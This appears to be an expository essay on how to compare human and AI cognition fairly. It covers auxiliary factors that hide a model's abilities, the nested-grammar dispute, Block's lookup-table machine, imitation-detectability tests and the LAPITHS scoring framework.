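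Firestone's second example is infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In one experiment, infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. They looked longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that they expected the object to fall, and that infants drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

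Such conclusions can fail when an experiment is repeated. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 conference talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes another puppet experiment, in which infants preferred a puppet that helped others to one that hindered them. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with many more infants, the preference disappeared.

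A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing doesn't require speech, so this result makes it more likely that the ability itself was missing.

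### Three rules for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to do for machines what the puppet shows did for infants. One is to give machines human limits. Networks misclassify "adversarial" images, which someone has altered slightly to cause errors, while people often can't see any change. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, but some alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display. This difference in input could help explain the different responses, which some researchers took as proof that machines process images in an astonishingly different way.

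In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for image alterations that would still fool them. To make these networks mistake a cat for a dog, the researchers had to add features that also look doglike to people. People who saw the altered image briefly also tended to call it a dog. The retina model may not fully explain this result, because the alterations also had to fool several networks at once. But the result fits Wolff and colleagues' finding that blurring a model's images makes its errors more like people's.

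Another rule is to test people under the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of striped bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, showing them such images with the network's label and one or more random labels, such as "bagel" or "school bus". People chose the network's label more often than chance. A label can easily fit an image better than a random one does, so this is modest evidence that people and networks see alike. It is better evidence that the response format made the networks look stranger than they were.

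The third rule is to fit the task to each species, because identical conditions are sometimes unfair. A psychologist comparing how rats and adults learn from rewards wouldn't use money for both. Ullman and colleagues found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture collapses when the patch shrinks below a critical size, while networks' accuracy on the same patches declines gradually. They concluded that people recognise objects by indivisible features and networks do not. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

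The networks still needed different patches than people did, so they rely on different features. Firestone considers this difference less important than the sharp drop that both show. That is reasonable if the claim is that people and networks share a kind of ability, but the difference matters if the claim is about their responses, because they will often give different answers to the same patch.

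Firestone also discusses networks that classify objects by texture instead of shape. After researchers retrained them on pictures whose texture did not indicate the object, the networks classified by shape. This shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that they could already use it before the retraining. The infants' case is different because they had not been taught about gravity before the puppet show.

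One difference remained after applying all three rules. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance, though they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Human limits can't explain why people did better, and both had the same response options. Ducklings and insects can learn similar tasks, so the problem doesn't seem specially suited to people. Firestone compares these networks to Nim. The result is from 2018, and Firestone mentions another approach that solved such problems, though inefficiently, so the result is evidence about how those networks learned, not about machines in general.

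### What can hide a language model's ability

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models. They argue that researchers readily question whether a model's success reflects real ability but too often assume that its failures show a lack of ability. A failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, which affects the result but isn't part of the ability under test. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

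A task may require more than the ability it is meant to test. To find out whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", we can ask it which sentence is better, or check which one it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that checking probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to answer questions about grammar. Mitchell describes a similar problem with visual puzzles like those in ARC. When models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

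A model may also answer incorrectly because it has too little computation. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." GPT-5 answered 47 per cent of the questions about these sentences correctly at low reasoning effort, and its score rose by about 42 percentage points at high effort. A researcher who tried only low effort might have concluded that GPT-5 can't understand such sentences.

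(The answer key has problems of its own here. It gives "no" as the answer to whether the man hunted the deer, and only 13 per cent of human responses to questions of this type were correct. But the sentence doesn't state what he hunted, and a deer is a fair guess.)

Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. They examined the networks' internals and found that a network could already contain a general method while memorised answers still worsened its results on new sums. Its score improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

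It can be hard to decide which demands are auxiliary. GPT-3 did well on puzzles such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'pqrs' change to?" But Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did substantially worse when the alphabet was scrambled, while people did about as well as before. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the printed alphabet. Researchers could test Webb and colleagues' explanation by printing each letter's position next to it. If the models then did as well as on the ordinary alphabet, counting was the obstacle.

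Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to dismiss a model's strategy because it differs from the human one. A program with a general method for addition can add, even if people use a different method, whereas a program that looks up sums in a giant table can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Whether a model uses the same process as people is a separate question.

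On one definition, competence is the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A person and a model that share a competence in this sense could both answer correctly under those conditions, but they may still make different mistakes when conditions are worse. Shared competence is therefore closer to human-level ability than to human-like behaviour.

### The nested-grammar dispute

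The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") nested inside another ("keys" and "are"). In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without "near the cabinet", the largest version was almost always right. When such a phrase was added and a singular noun stood between two plural ones, GPT-2 did worse than chance on the inner verb. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", for example, it would prefer "hold" to "holds". People had done better than chance in an earlier experiment, so the researchers saw a weakness in how the models process nested structure.

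The earlier experiment, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), tested Italian speakers in Italian, while GPT-2 was tested in English. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the people also received substantial training, with examples, instructions and feedback. GPT-2 received only the beginning of each sentence, with no indication that grammar was being tested.

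Lampinen made the conditions for people and models more equal by putting either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. The models were two versions of Chinchilla, a language model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Lappin (2026) summarises the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received, but with it the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version beat people on almost all the structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

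Chinchilla is far larger than GPT-2, so the examples alone may not explain why Lampinen's results differ from those of Lakretz and colleagues. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the prompt matters, because the models stayed the same. Either way, the original comparison can't show that people have an ability that language models lack.

Amouyal and colleagues also tested people who had no training in nested sentences. Each participant did two practice items and then read a single test sentence. For some, this was a nested sentence such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." On questions like "Who did the student like?", people were right 32 per cent of the time and GPT-5 98 per cent. This time the conditions favoured the model. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer, while GPT-5 had the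 whole sentence in its prompt. The low human score therefore doesn't show that English speakers don't know English grammar.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, and finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle nested sentences. But when Amouyal and colleagues let a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters reason before answering, its score on doubly nested sentences rose from 25 to 86 per cent. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 33 points. Reasoning made the smallest Qwen model worse, so extra time helps only models that can use it.

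Models are still limited in how much nesting they can handle. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on sentences with up to six levels of complexity. They did worse as the complexity increased, and relied more on which meaning was plausible than on the grammar. Reasoning improved accuracy but didn't eliminate these errors.

### A flattering picture of people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) argues that machines often look bad because critics overestimate people. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. It has distorted research on animals too. In some comparisons, children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas.

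Critics often object that neural networks need millions of examples, whereas a child seems to learn what a toy looks like from one encounter. Buckner instead counts each view the child gets as an example. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, which could bring the total to tens of thousands. This count seems generous, because consecutive views of a toy are nearly identical and the 14 million images in ImageNet are far more varied, but counting the whole encounter as a single example is clearly wrong.

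Critics also complain that machines find ways to collect rewards without doing what their designers wanted, but people do this too. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a few points.

Judging whether an AI system is human-like by scoring it against correct answers is a similar mistake. It compares the system with a person who never gets anything wrong, but people sometimes get even easy questions wrong.

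Buckner also warns that people can define competence to suit themselves. If a model succeeds, a critic can always reply that it hasn't "really" learned. A model's defenders can do the same by blaming every failure on another auxiliary factor. To make this defence testable, they should name the factor and predict that the errors will disappear without it.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

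Firestone's rules assume that a sufficiently fair test can reveal the same ability in people and machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They point out that a heart monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Similarly, an intelligence or personality test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has the trait.

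Psychologists can check whether a test works in the same way for two groups. In a simple model, a person's answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the person's level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, and the loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. The test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If it doesn't, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

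Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality item that asks whether someone is inventive. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variation in answers. With standardised scores, this share is the square of the loading. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the share about 6 per cent.

An average score can hide differences in how models and people respond. Suppose a test of extraversion asks you to rate, from 1 to 5, how much you agree that you are talkative, and then how much you agree that you tend to be quiet. The second item is scored in reverse, so a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to both gets an average of 3, which looks like a typical human score but only reflects a habit of choosing the same option.

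The GPT-4 experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the 100 runs all came from one model, while the 470 people differed in how open-minded they were. If the model was equally open-minded in every run, differences between its answers would be mostly noise, and the loading would be low even if the test suited the model perfectly. One person who took the test 100 times might produce a similar result. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and that there is no agreed definition of a representative sample of models.

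Sühr and colleagues' general objection doesn't depend on this experiment. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law could raise its overall score considerably, but it would be strange to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general. They therefore want researchers to define traits that distinguish AI models from each other and to build tests for those traits. Equal test conditions wouldn't be enough to answer the objection, because even if a person and a model took the same exam with the same preparation, the score might predict how well the person would do in a job but not how well the model would.

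As noted earlier, however, the objection is much weaker against a claim that is only about responses.

### What each kind of claim requires

Suppose researchers test people and three systems on nested sentences, first showing one word at a time and then leaving the whole sentence on the screen. These made-up results are the percentages of correct answers:

| | One word at a time | Whole sentence visible |
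|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 90% |
| System A | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 30% | 90% |
| System C | 30% | 30% |

The second column is the better guide to ability because the task there relies much less on memory. Systems A and B do as well as people on that task. System C does not, so its human-like score in the first column probably has a different cause. Before concluding that C lacks the ability, researchers should check whether something else, such as an unfamiliar answer format, is getting in the way. To draw conclusions about a broader trait, such as verbal intelligence, they must also show that the test measures that trait in machines.

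A system can count as human-like only if it matches people's accuracy in both columns. System A fails because its accuracy doesn't fall when people's does. System B passes, but researchers would still need to check that it misses the same sentences as people and gives the same wrong answers. People's errors should count even though they come from limited memory, because memory limits are part of how people read.

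This is why Oh and Linzen want to weaken the memory of language models used to model human readers. They cite evidence that such a model better predicts how hard people find nested sentences if it gives less weight to common words, which people are unlikely to remember.

Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, despite having a human brain. The low score would correctly show that the child doesn't respond as adults do. But it would be wrong to infer that the child's brain works in a fundamentally different way, or that the child lacks every ability on which the score is low. These claims can't be distinguished using an answer key. The correct answers are the same in both columns of the table, and anyone who saw only the first column couldn't tell system B from system C.

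## When matching responses do not show a matching process

Suppose system B, which read nested sentences as accurately as people under both conditions, also misses the same sentences and gives the same wrong answers. It still might not process sentences as people do, because different processes can produce the same responses.

Geirhos and colleagues use two methods of sorting a list to explain why matching responses do not show a matching process. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, then does the same with each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both always produce the same sorted list. They conclude that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient.

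Two systems that share a strategy have to make the same errors only when the strategy itself causes those errors. If a program fails at random on one item in ten, two copies of it share a strategy, but their errors overlap no more than chance predicts.

The two sorting methods do differ in how much work they need. On a list of 1,000 items already in order, Quicksort makes 499,500 comparisons if it always picks the first item as its pivot, while Mergesort makes fewer than 9,000. Someone could tell the methods apart by timing them, but not by looking only at the sorted lists.

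### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type within an hour, provided at least one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The programmers might give it the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly about anything for an hour.

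Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but his moves show the grandmasters' skill, not his own.

Block doesn't think intelligence requires a human process. He argues that if Martians behaved just like us but their minds worked differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. In his view, the table machine is unintelligent because it only looks things up. Whether he is right doesn't affect a claim of likeness, because the machine would respond like Aunt Bertha without thinking like her even if we called it intelligent.

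Critics have objected that such a machine could never exist. Block's own rough estimate assumes $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites McDermott's calculation that a table for 50 exchanges would have about $10^{22278}$ entries. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

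Other critics dispute the verdict that the machine is unintelligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the machine does process information, which might be enough for some degree of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts the verdict but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it is unintelligent.

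Shieber (2006) proposes a compromise. If we make weak assumptions about which machines could really exist, passing the test can count as statistical, though not logical, proof of intelligence. On Block's figures, if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, a machine that stores one reply to each possible remark would have to cover $10^{750}$ different sequences of remarks. A machine with room for $10^{100}$ would cover only one in $10^{650}$, so it would almost certainly fail if the judge chose remarks at random. Real judges are more predictable, and Block suggests that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people. The statistical argument is therefore much stronger for long, unpredictable conversations than for short, ordinary ones.

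Block's machine is physically impossible as a conversationalist, but a version that only had to take a fixed test would fit on a phone. A table with 4,407 rows could hold people's ratings of every statement in the common-sense study by Nguyen and colleagues. A program that sampled its answers from this table would reproduce the response distribution for every statement, with a total variation distance of nearly 0 over many runs. It would have no common sense and could not rate a statement outside the table.

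### Letting judges decide

Researchers can also do without an answer key by asking judges whether a response came from a person or a machine. This suits tasks with many good answers. If one person lists a dog, a ball and a tree in a picture and another lists a fence, a child and a dog, both may be right.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran such tests on six tasks. They collected 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In each of the main tests, the judge decided whether a single response came from a human. Half of the responses did come from humans.

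The researchers summarised the verdicts as imitation detectability:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(H|H) + P(M|M)\big).$$

Here $P(H|H)$ is the share of human responses that judges called human, and $P(M|M)$ is the share of machine responses that they called machine-made. A score of 1 means judges were always right, and guessing would give 0.5. For image captions, human judges recognised 67 per cent of the human ones and 46 per cent of the machine ones, so $D$ was about 0.57.

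Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled examples. The scores below come from the shares of correct verdicts that they report:

| Task | Human judges | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an image | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Say the first word that another word brings to mind | 0.53 | better than people |
| Hold a conversation | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Name the main colour of an image | 0.58 | worse than people |
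| Name three things in an image | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Look around an image (eye movements) | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The classifiers were trained on far more examples than the human judges were given. When the researchers gave both the same small number of examples, people did better on captions and colours, the two were about equal on conversation, and the classifiers still did better on the other three tasks. In the main comparison for conversation, however, the classifiers were given only single sentences, while people saw the whole exchange.

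There is an exact link between detectability and the distance between response distributions. Suppose a judge calls a set of answers $A$ human and all other answers machine-made. If people give an answer from this set with probability $P(A)$ and the machine does so with probability $Q(A)$, then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(A) + 1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

The largest possible value of $P(A) - Q(A)$ is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible judge scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$. If 60 per cent of people say a dress is blue, 40 per cent say white, and a model always says blue, the distance is 0.4. The best judge labels every "white" answer human and every "blue" answer machine-made, and scores 0.7.

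No real judge can do better than this limit. The classifiers' score for captions therefore implies that the distance between people's captions and the models' is at least 0.55, ignoring sampling error. The human judges' score alone implies only that it is at least 0.13. When judges can't tell people from machines, the responses may be alike, or the judges may have missed the differences.

In the eye-movement task, human judges did no better than chance when Zhang and colleagues took eye movements from one image and laid them over another. The judges did notice something wrong 82 per cent of the time when the supposed gaze stayed on a single random point. So fooling these judges is weak evidence that a model looks at pictures as people do.

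Judges who see one answer at a time also can't notice a lack of variety. "Blue" is a normal human answer, even from a model that gives it on every run. On the colour task, the classifiers did slightly better than chance using only the colour words, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because people's answers include many rare colours.

Judges called conversations between two people human 64 per cent of the time, and conversations between Blenderbot, an older chatbot, and another machine 67 per cent of the time. Yet the classifiers detected Blenderbot more easily than any other model. Its responses evidently fit the judges' idea of how people talk better than they fit how people actually talk.

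Judges did much better when they could ask their own questions. In a live version, each judge questioned both a person and GPT-3.5, and judges identified the machine every time, partly because it refused some questions. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards they had disabled, judges made some mistakes but improved as the conversation went on. All of these models are now old, and the most recent one in the study, GPT-4o, already scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on the six tasks. A newer model would probably be harder to identify, but judges will probably still do better when they can ask questions than when they only watch a conversation.

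### Confusing human-like with good

A judge may also apply the wrong standard. In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write scenes in which characters display psychological patterns, such as overconfidence or giving in to a group. Three human experts and a model judge, GPT-5-mini, assessed 100 scenes. For "anthropomorphism", the experts gave an average score of 84.6 out of 100, while GPT-5-mini gave 53.8. The correlation between their scores was only 0.43.

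In one scene, a character defensively blamed another group for a failure. People often do this, and psychologists call it the ultimate attribution error. The judge gave an overall rating of 5 out of 100, citing a lack of empathy. Wang and colleagues call this "normative confounding", meaning that the judge marks down realistic behaviour because it is unpleasant.

The proposed remedy is to replace the overall rating with a checklist of specific behaviours. Disapproval can influence raters less when they are asked whether the character attributes failure to external factors than when they are asked how human the character seems. With checklists for individual patterns, the experts and the model gave almost the same average (38.4 and 37.8 on a scale from −100 to 100), and the correlation rose to 0.90.

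The averages don't prove that disapproval caused the gap. GPT-5-mini may give lower ratings in general, and specific questions would probably improve agreement whatever the cause. A direct test would compare its ratings of pleasant and unpleasant characters that experts consider equally realistic. The checklists also come from AI-written summaries of psychological research, so a high score means that a character behaves as those summaries describe, which is not quite the same as behaving like people someone has observed.

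The confusion matters because a judge who rewards empathy and good sense is still scoring responses against an answer key, one that lists how people ought to behave.

### Evidence about process

Quicksort and Mergesort can produce the same sorted list through different steps. When two systems give matching responses, researchers can look for similar differences by comparing how long each item takes, what each system has worked out partway through, and which mechanisms it contains.

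Response times are useful evidence if they come from the process itself. According to Hick's law, people take longer to choose when the choice is more uncertain. Binz and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each choice from the probabilities given by Centaur, their model trained on records of psychology experiments. This uncertainty predicted people's response times well, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this result gives no new information about process. Because the uncertainty is calculated from the choice probabilities, a model that predicts choices well will automatically predict response times well wherever Hick's law holds.

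The objection is sound. A better test would measure how much computation the model does before answering, such as the number of steps it takes, and check whether it does the most on the items that take people longest. Total running time is much less informative, because a faster chip would change it without changing the process.

Intermediate steps can distinguish processes that end in the same mistake, such as the wrong sum in Turing's game. If we interrupted a person after they had added two columns of 34957 + 70764, they would have only the last two digits, 21. A machine that gets its wrong answer by subtracting 100 from the correct sum would first have all six digits of that sum. We could see this by looking inside the machine, but asking it to write out its steps might not reveal it, because written steps are also responses and the machine could make them up afterwards.

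Anyone making a claim about mechanism also has to specify a level of detail. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. The calculation follows your brain's physics exactly, but Block denies that the computer is doing philosophy when you are. At the other extreme, the description "takes in a question and gives an answer" fits people and the table machine equally well. Da Pelo and colleagues quote an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Researchers don't need that much likeness, so they have to choose which features of the human process a model should share.

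### The LAPITHS scoring scheme

LAPITHS is a framework for making that choice explicit. Da Pelo and colleagues apply it to Centaur's performance on the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards. A player first chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other planet. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, each with a slowly changing chance of giving treasure.

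In this task, choices alone can reveal something about how a player decides. Suppose a rocket lands on the planet it reaches less often, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while a player who plans will take the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. People use a mixture of the two strategies, and some rely mostly on one.

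From theories of how people do this, Da Pelo and colleagues derive four requirements for a model:

- It updates its estimate of a choice's value after each reward, in proportion to how surprising the reward was.
- It plans by combining the chance of reaching each planet with that planet's value. If the planets are worth 0.6 and 0.2, the rocket that usually flies to the better one is worth $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$.
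- It remembers its first choice until the reward arrives.
- Its memory is limited to a few items, like people's.

The first two have a weight of one third each and the memory requirements one sixth each. Centaur gets credit only for remembering, so its structural score is about 0.17. The overall score combines this with two others:

| Part | Weight | What it covers | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.5 | required mechanisms that the model has | 0.17 |
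| Generality | 0.25 | range of abilities, half of it for sensing and movement | 0.37 |
| Performance match | 0.25 | accuracy, error patterns and response times | 0.96 |
| Overall | | | 0.42 |

The performance match is the part closest to the comparisons of responses discussed so far, and it is surprisingly crude. For each benchmark $i$, an assessor decides whether the model replicates human error patterns and enters $E_i = +1$ for yes or $-1$ for no. If $\bar{E}$ is the average, the error score is

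$$E = \frac{\bar{E} + 1}{2},$$

which is just the share of benchmarks that got a yes. The framework sets no threshold. When CLIP saw blurred images, its error consistency with people came close to the level between people. One assessor could reasonably call that a match and another could refuse. A model that narrowly misses and a model whose errors have nothing in common with people's both get −1. The yes or no also doesn't record whether the assessor compared which items were wrong, which wrong answers were given, or only some overall pattern.

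The accuracy score, $1/(1 + |\bar{\Delta}|)$, has different problems. $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference between the model's accuracy and people's across benchmarks, so positive and negative differences cancel out. A model that scores 40 points above people on one benchmark and 40 points below on another gets a perfect 1. The score also can't fall below 0.5, because accuracies differ by at most 1.

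The two-step task has no correct answers to count, so Da Pelo and colleagues used Centaur's loss in predicting people's choices. Centaur had a loss of 0.51 and a standard psychological model had 0.58, a difference of 0.07, which gives a score of 0.93. But a lower loss is better, so the formula lowers Centaur's score for predicting people more accurately than the psychological model did. A model with a loss of 0.65, which predicts people worse than either, would also have scored 0.93.

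The response-time score depends on the difference between the model's time and people's time, divided by people's time. If people take two seconds and a model takes one, the model scores 0.67. Running the model on a chip half as fast would raise its score to 1. Centaur has no response-time score because no suitable times were available.

The structural score is the main contribution, and it distinguishes cases that a comparison of responses can't. For example, a table of recorded choices could have a near-perfect performance match but would have a structural score close to 0. However, the score relies on yes-or-no judgements that are open to dispute. Da Pelo and colleagues deny that Centaur updates its estimates after each reward, because its weights stay fixed during the task. But its prompt contains the whole history of rewards, and a network with fixed weights might keep running estimates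 in its internal activity. Researchers would have to examine that activity to find out.

These judgements affect the overall score more than the weights do. When the researchers varied the weights by 30 per cent, the overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. If Centaur turned out to meet the updating requirement, its structural score would rise to about 0.5 and its overall score to about 0.59. The requirements come from a theory of how people learn, so if the theory is wrong, a model could lose marks for lacking a mechanism that people lack too.

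The separate scores are more informative than the overall score, which obscures the distinction the framework is meant to draw. A model with a structural score of 0.5 and a performance match of 0.31 would get the same overall score as Centaur, 0.42, if it had the same generality, though it would be a very different kind of model.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce. They had five general-purpose models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1, make the choices using information about the task's rewards. This included where the treasure was on the current trial, which the human players couldn't know. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. When the researchers removed the information, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for guessing. So the experiment doesn't show that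 general-purpose models can match Centaur on equal terms.

In a related test, the researchers showed the models an example of average activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to predict the activity for each choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated at 0.93 with real recordings across the regions. But some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so the model may have done little more than repeat the example. High correlations with brain activity, like high benchmark scores, can therefore be easy for a model to get without using the same process as people.

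### When responses are all that matters

Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur is an excellent emulator of behaviour. That may be enough for a company simulating its customers, or for a delivery robot predicting whether a pedestrian will step aside. If the predictions are right, it makes no practical difference whether the system reached them as a person would. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider imitation worth measuring in its own right, partly because fraudsters can use it too, and take no position on whether it shows intelligence.

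This is a good reply, as long as the match holds on new tasks. People rarely need to simulate responses they have already recorded. The company wants to know how customers will react to a product that doesn't exist yet, so it has no purchase records for it.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a new task. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets, and it still predicted people's choices well. That rules out a lookup table that depends on the exact wording, but the structure of the task was the same. A harder test would be to tell players halfway through that the rockets have swapped their usual planets. Players who plan can switch rockets at once, while players who repeat what was rewarded have to learn from disappointing results. A model that had only learned how choices usually follow rewards might predict the wrong reaction,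 even if it had matched people perfectly until then.

So even someone who cares only about responses has a reason to study process. Two models that fit the existing data equally well can make different predictions about a new situation, and knowing how they work helps identify where they will differ. But researchers still have to compare the models' responses with people's. A model could contain every mechanism on the LAPITHS list and still learn twice as fast as people do. A comparison of its choices with theirs would reveal the difference.
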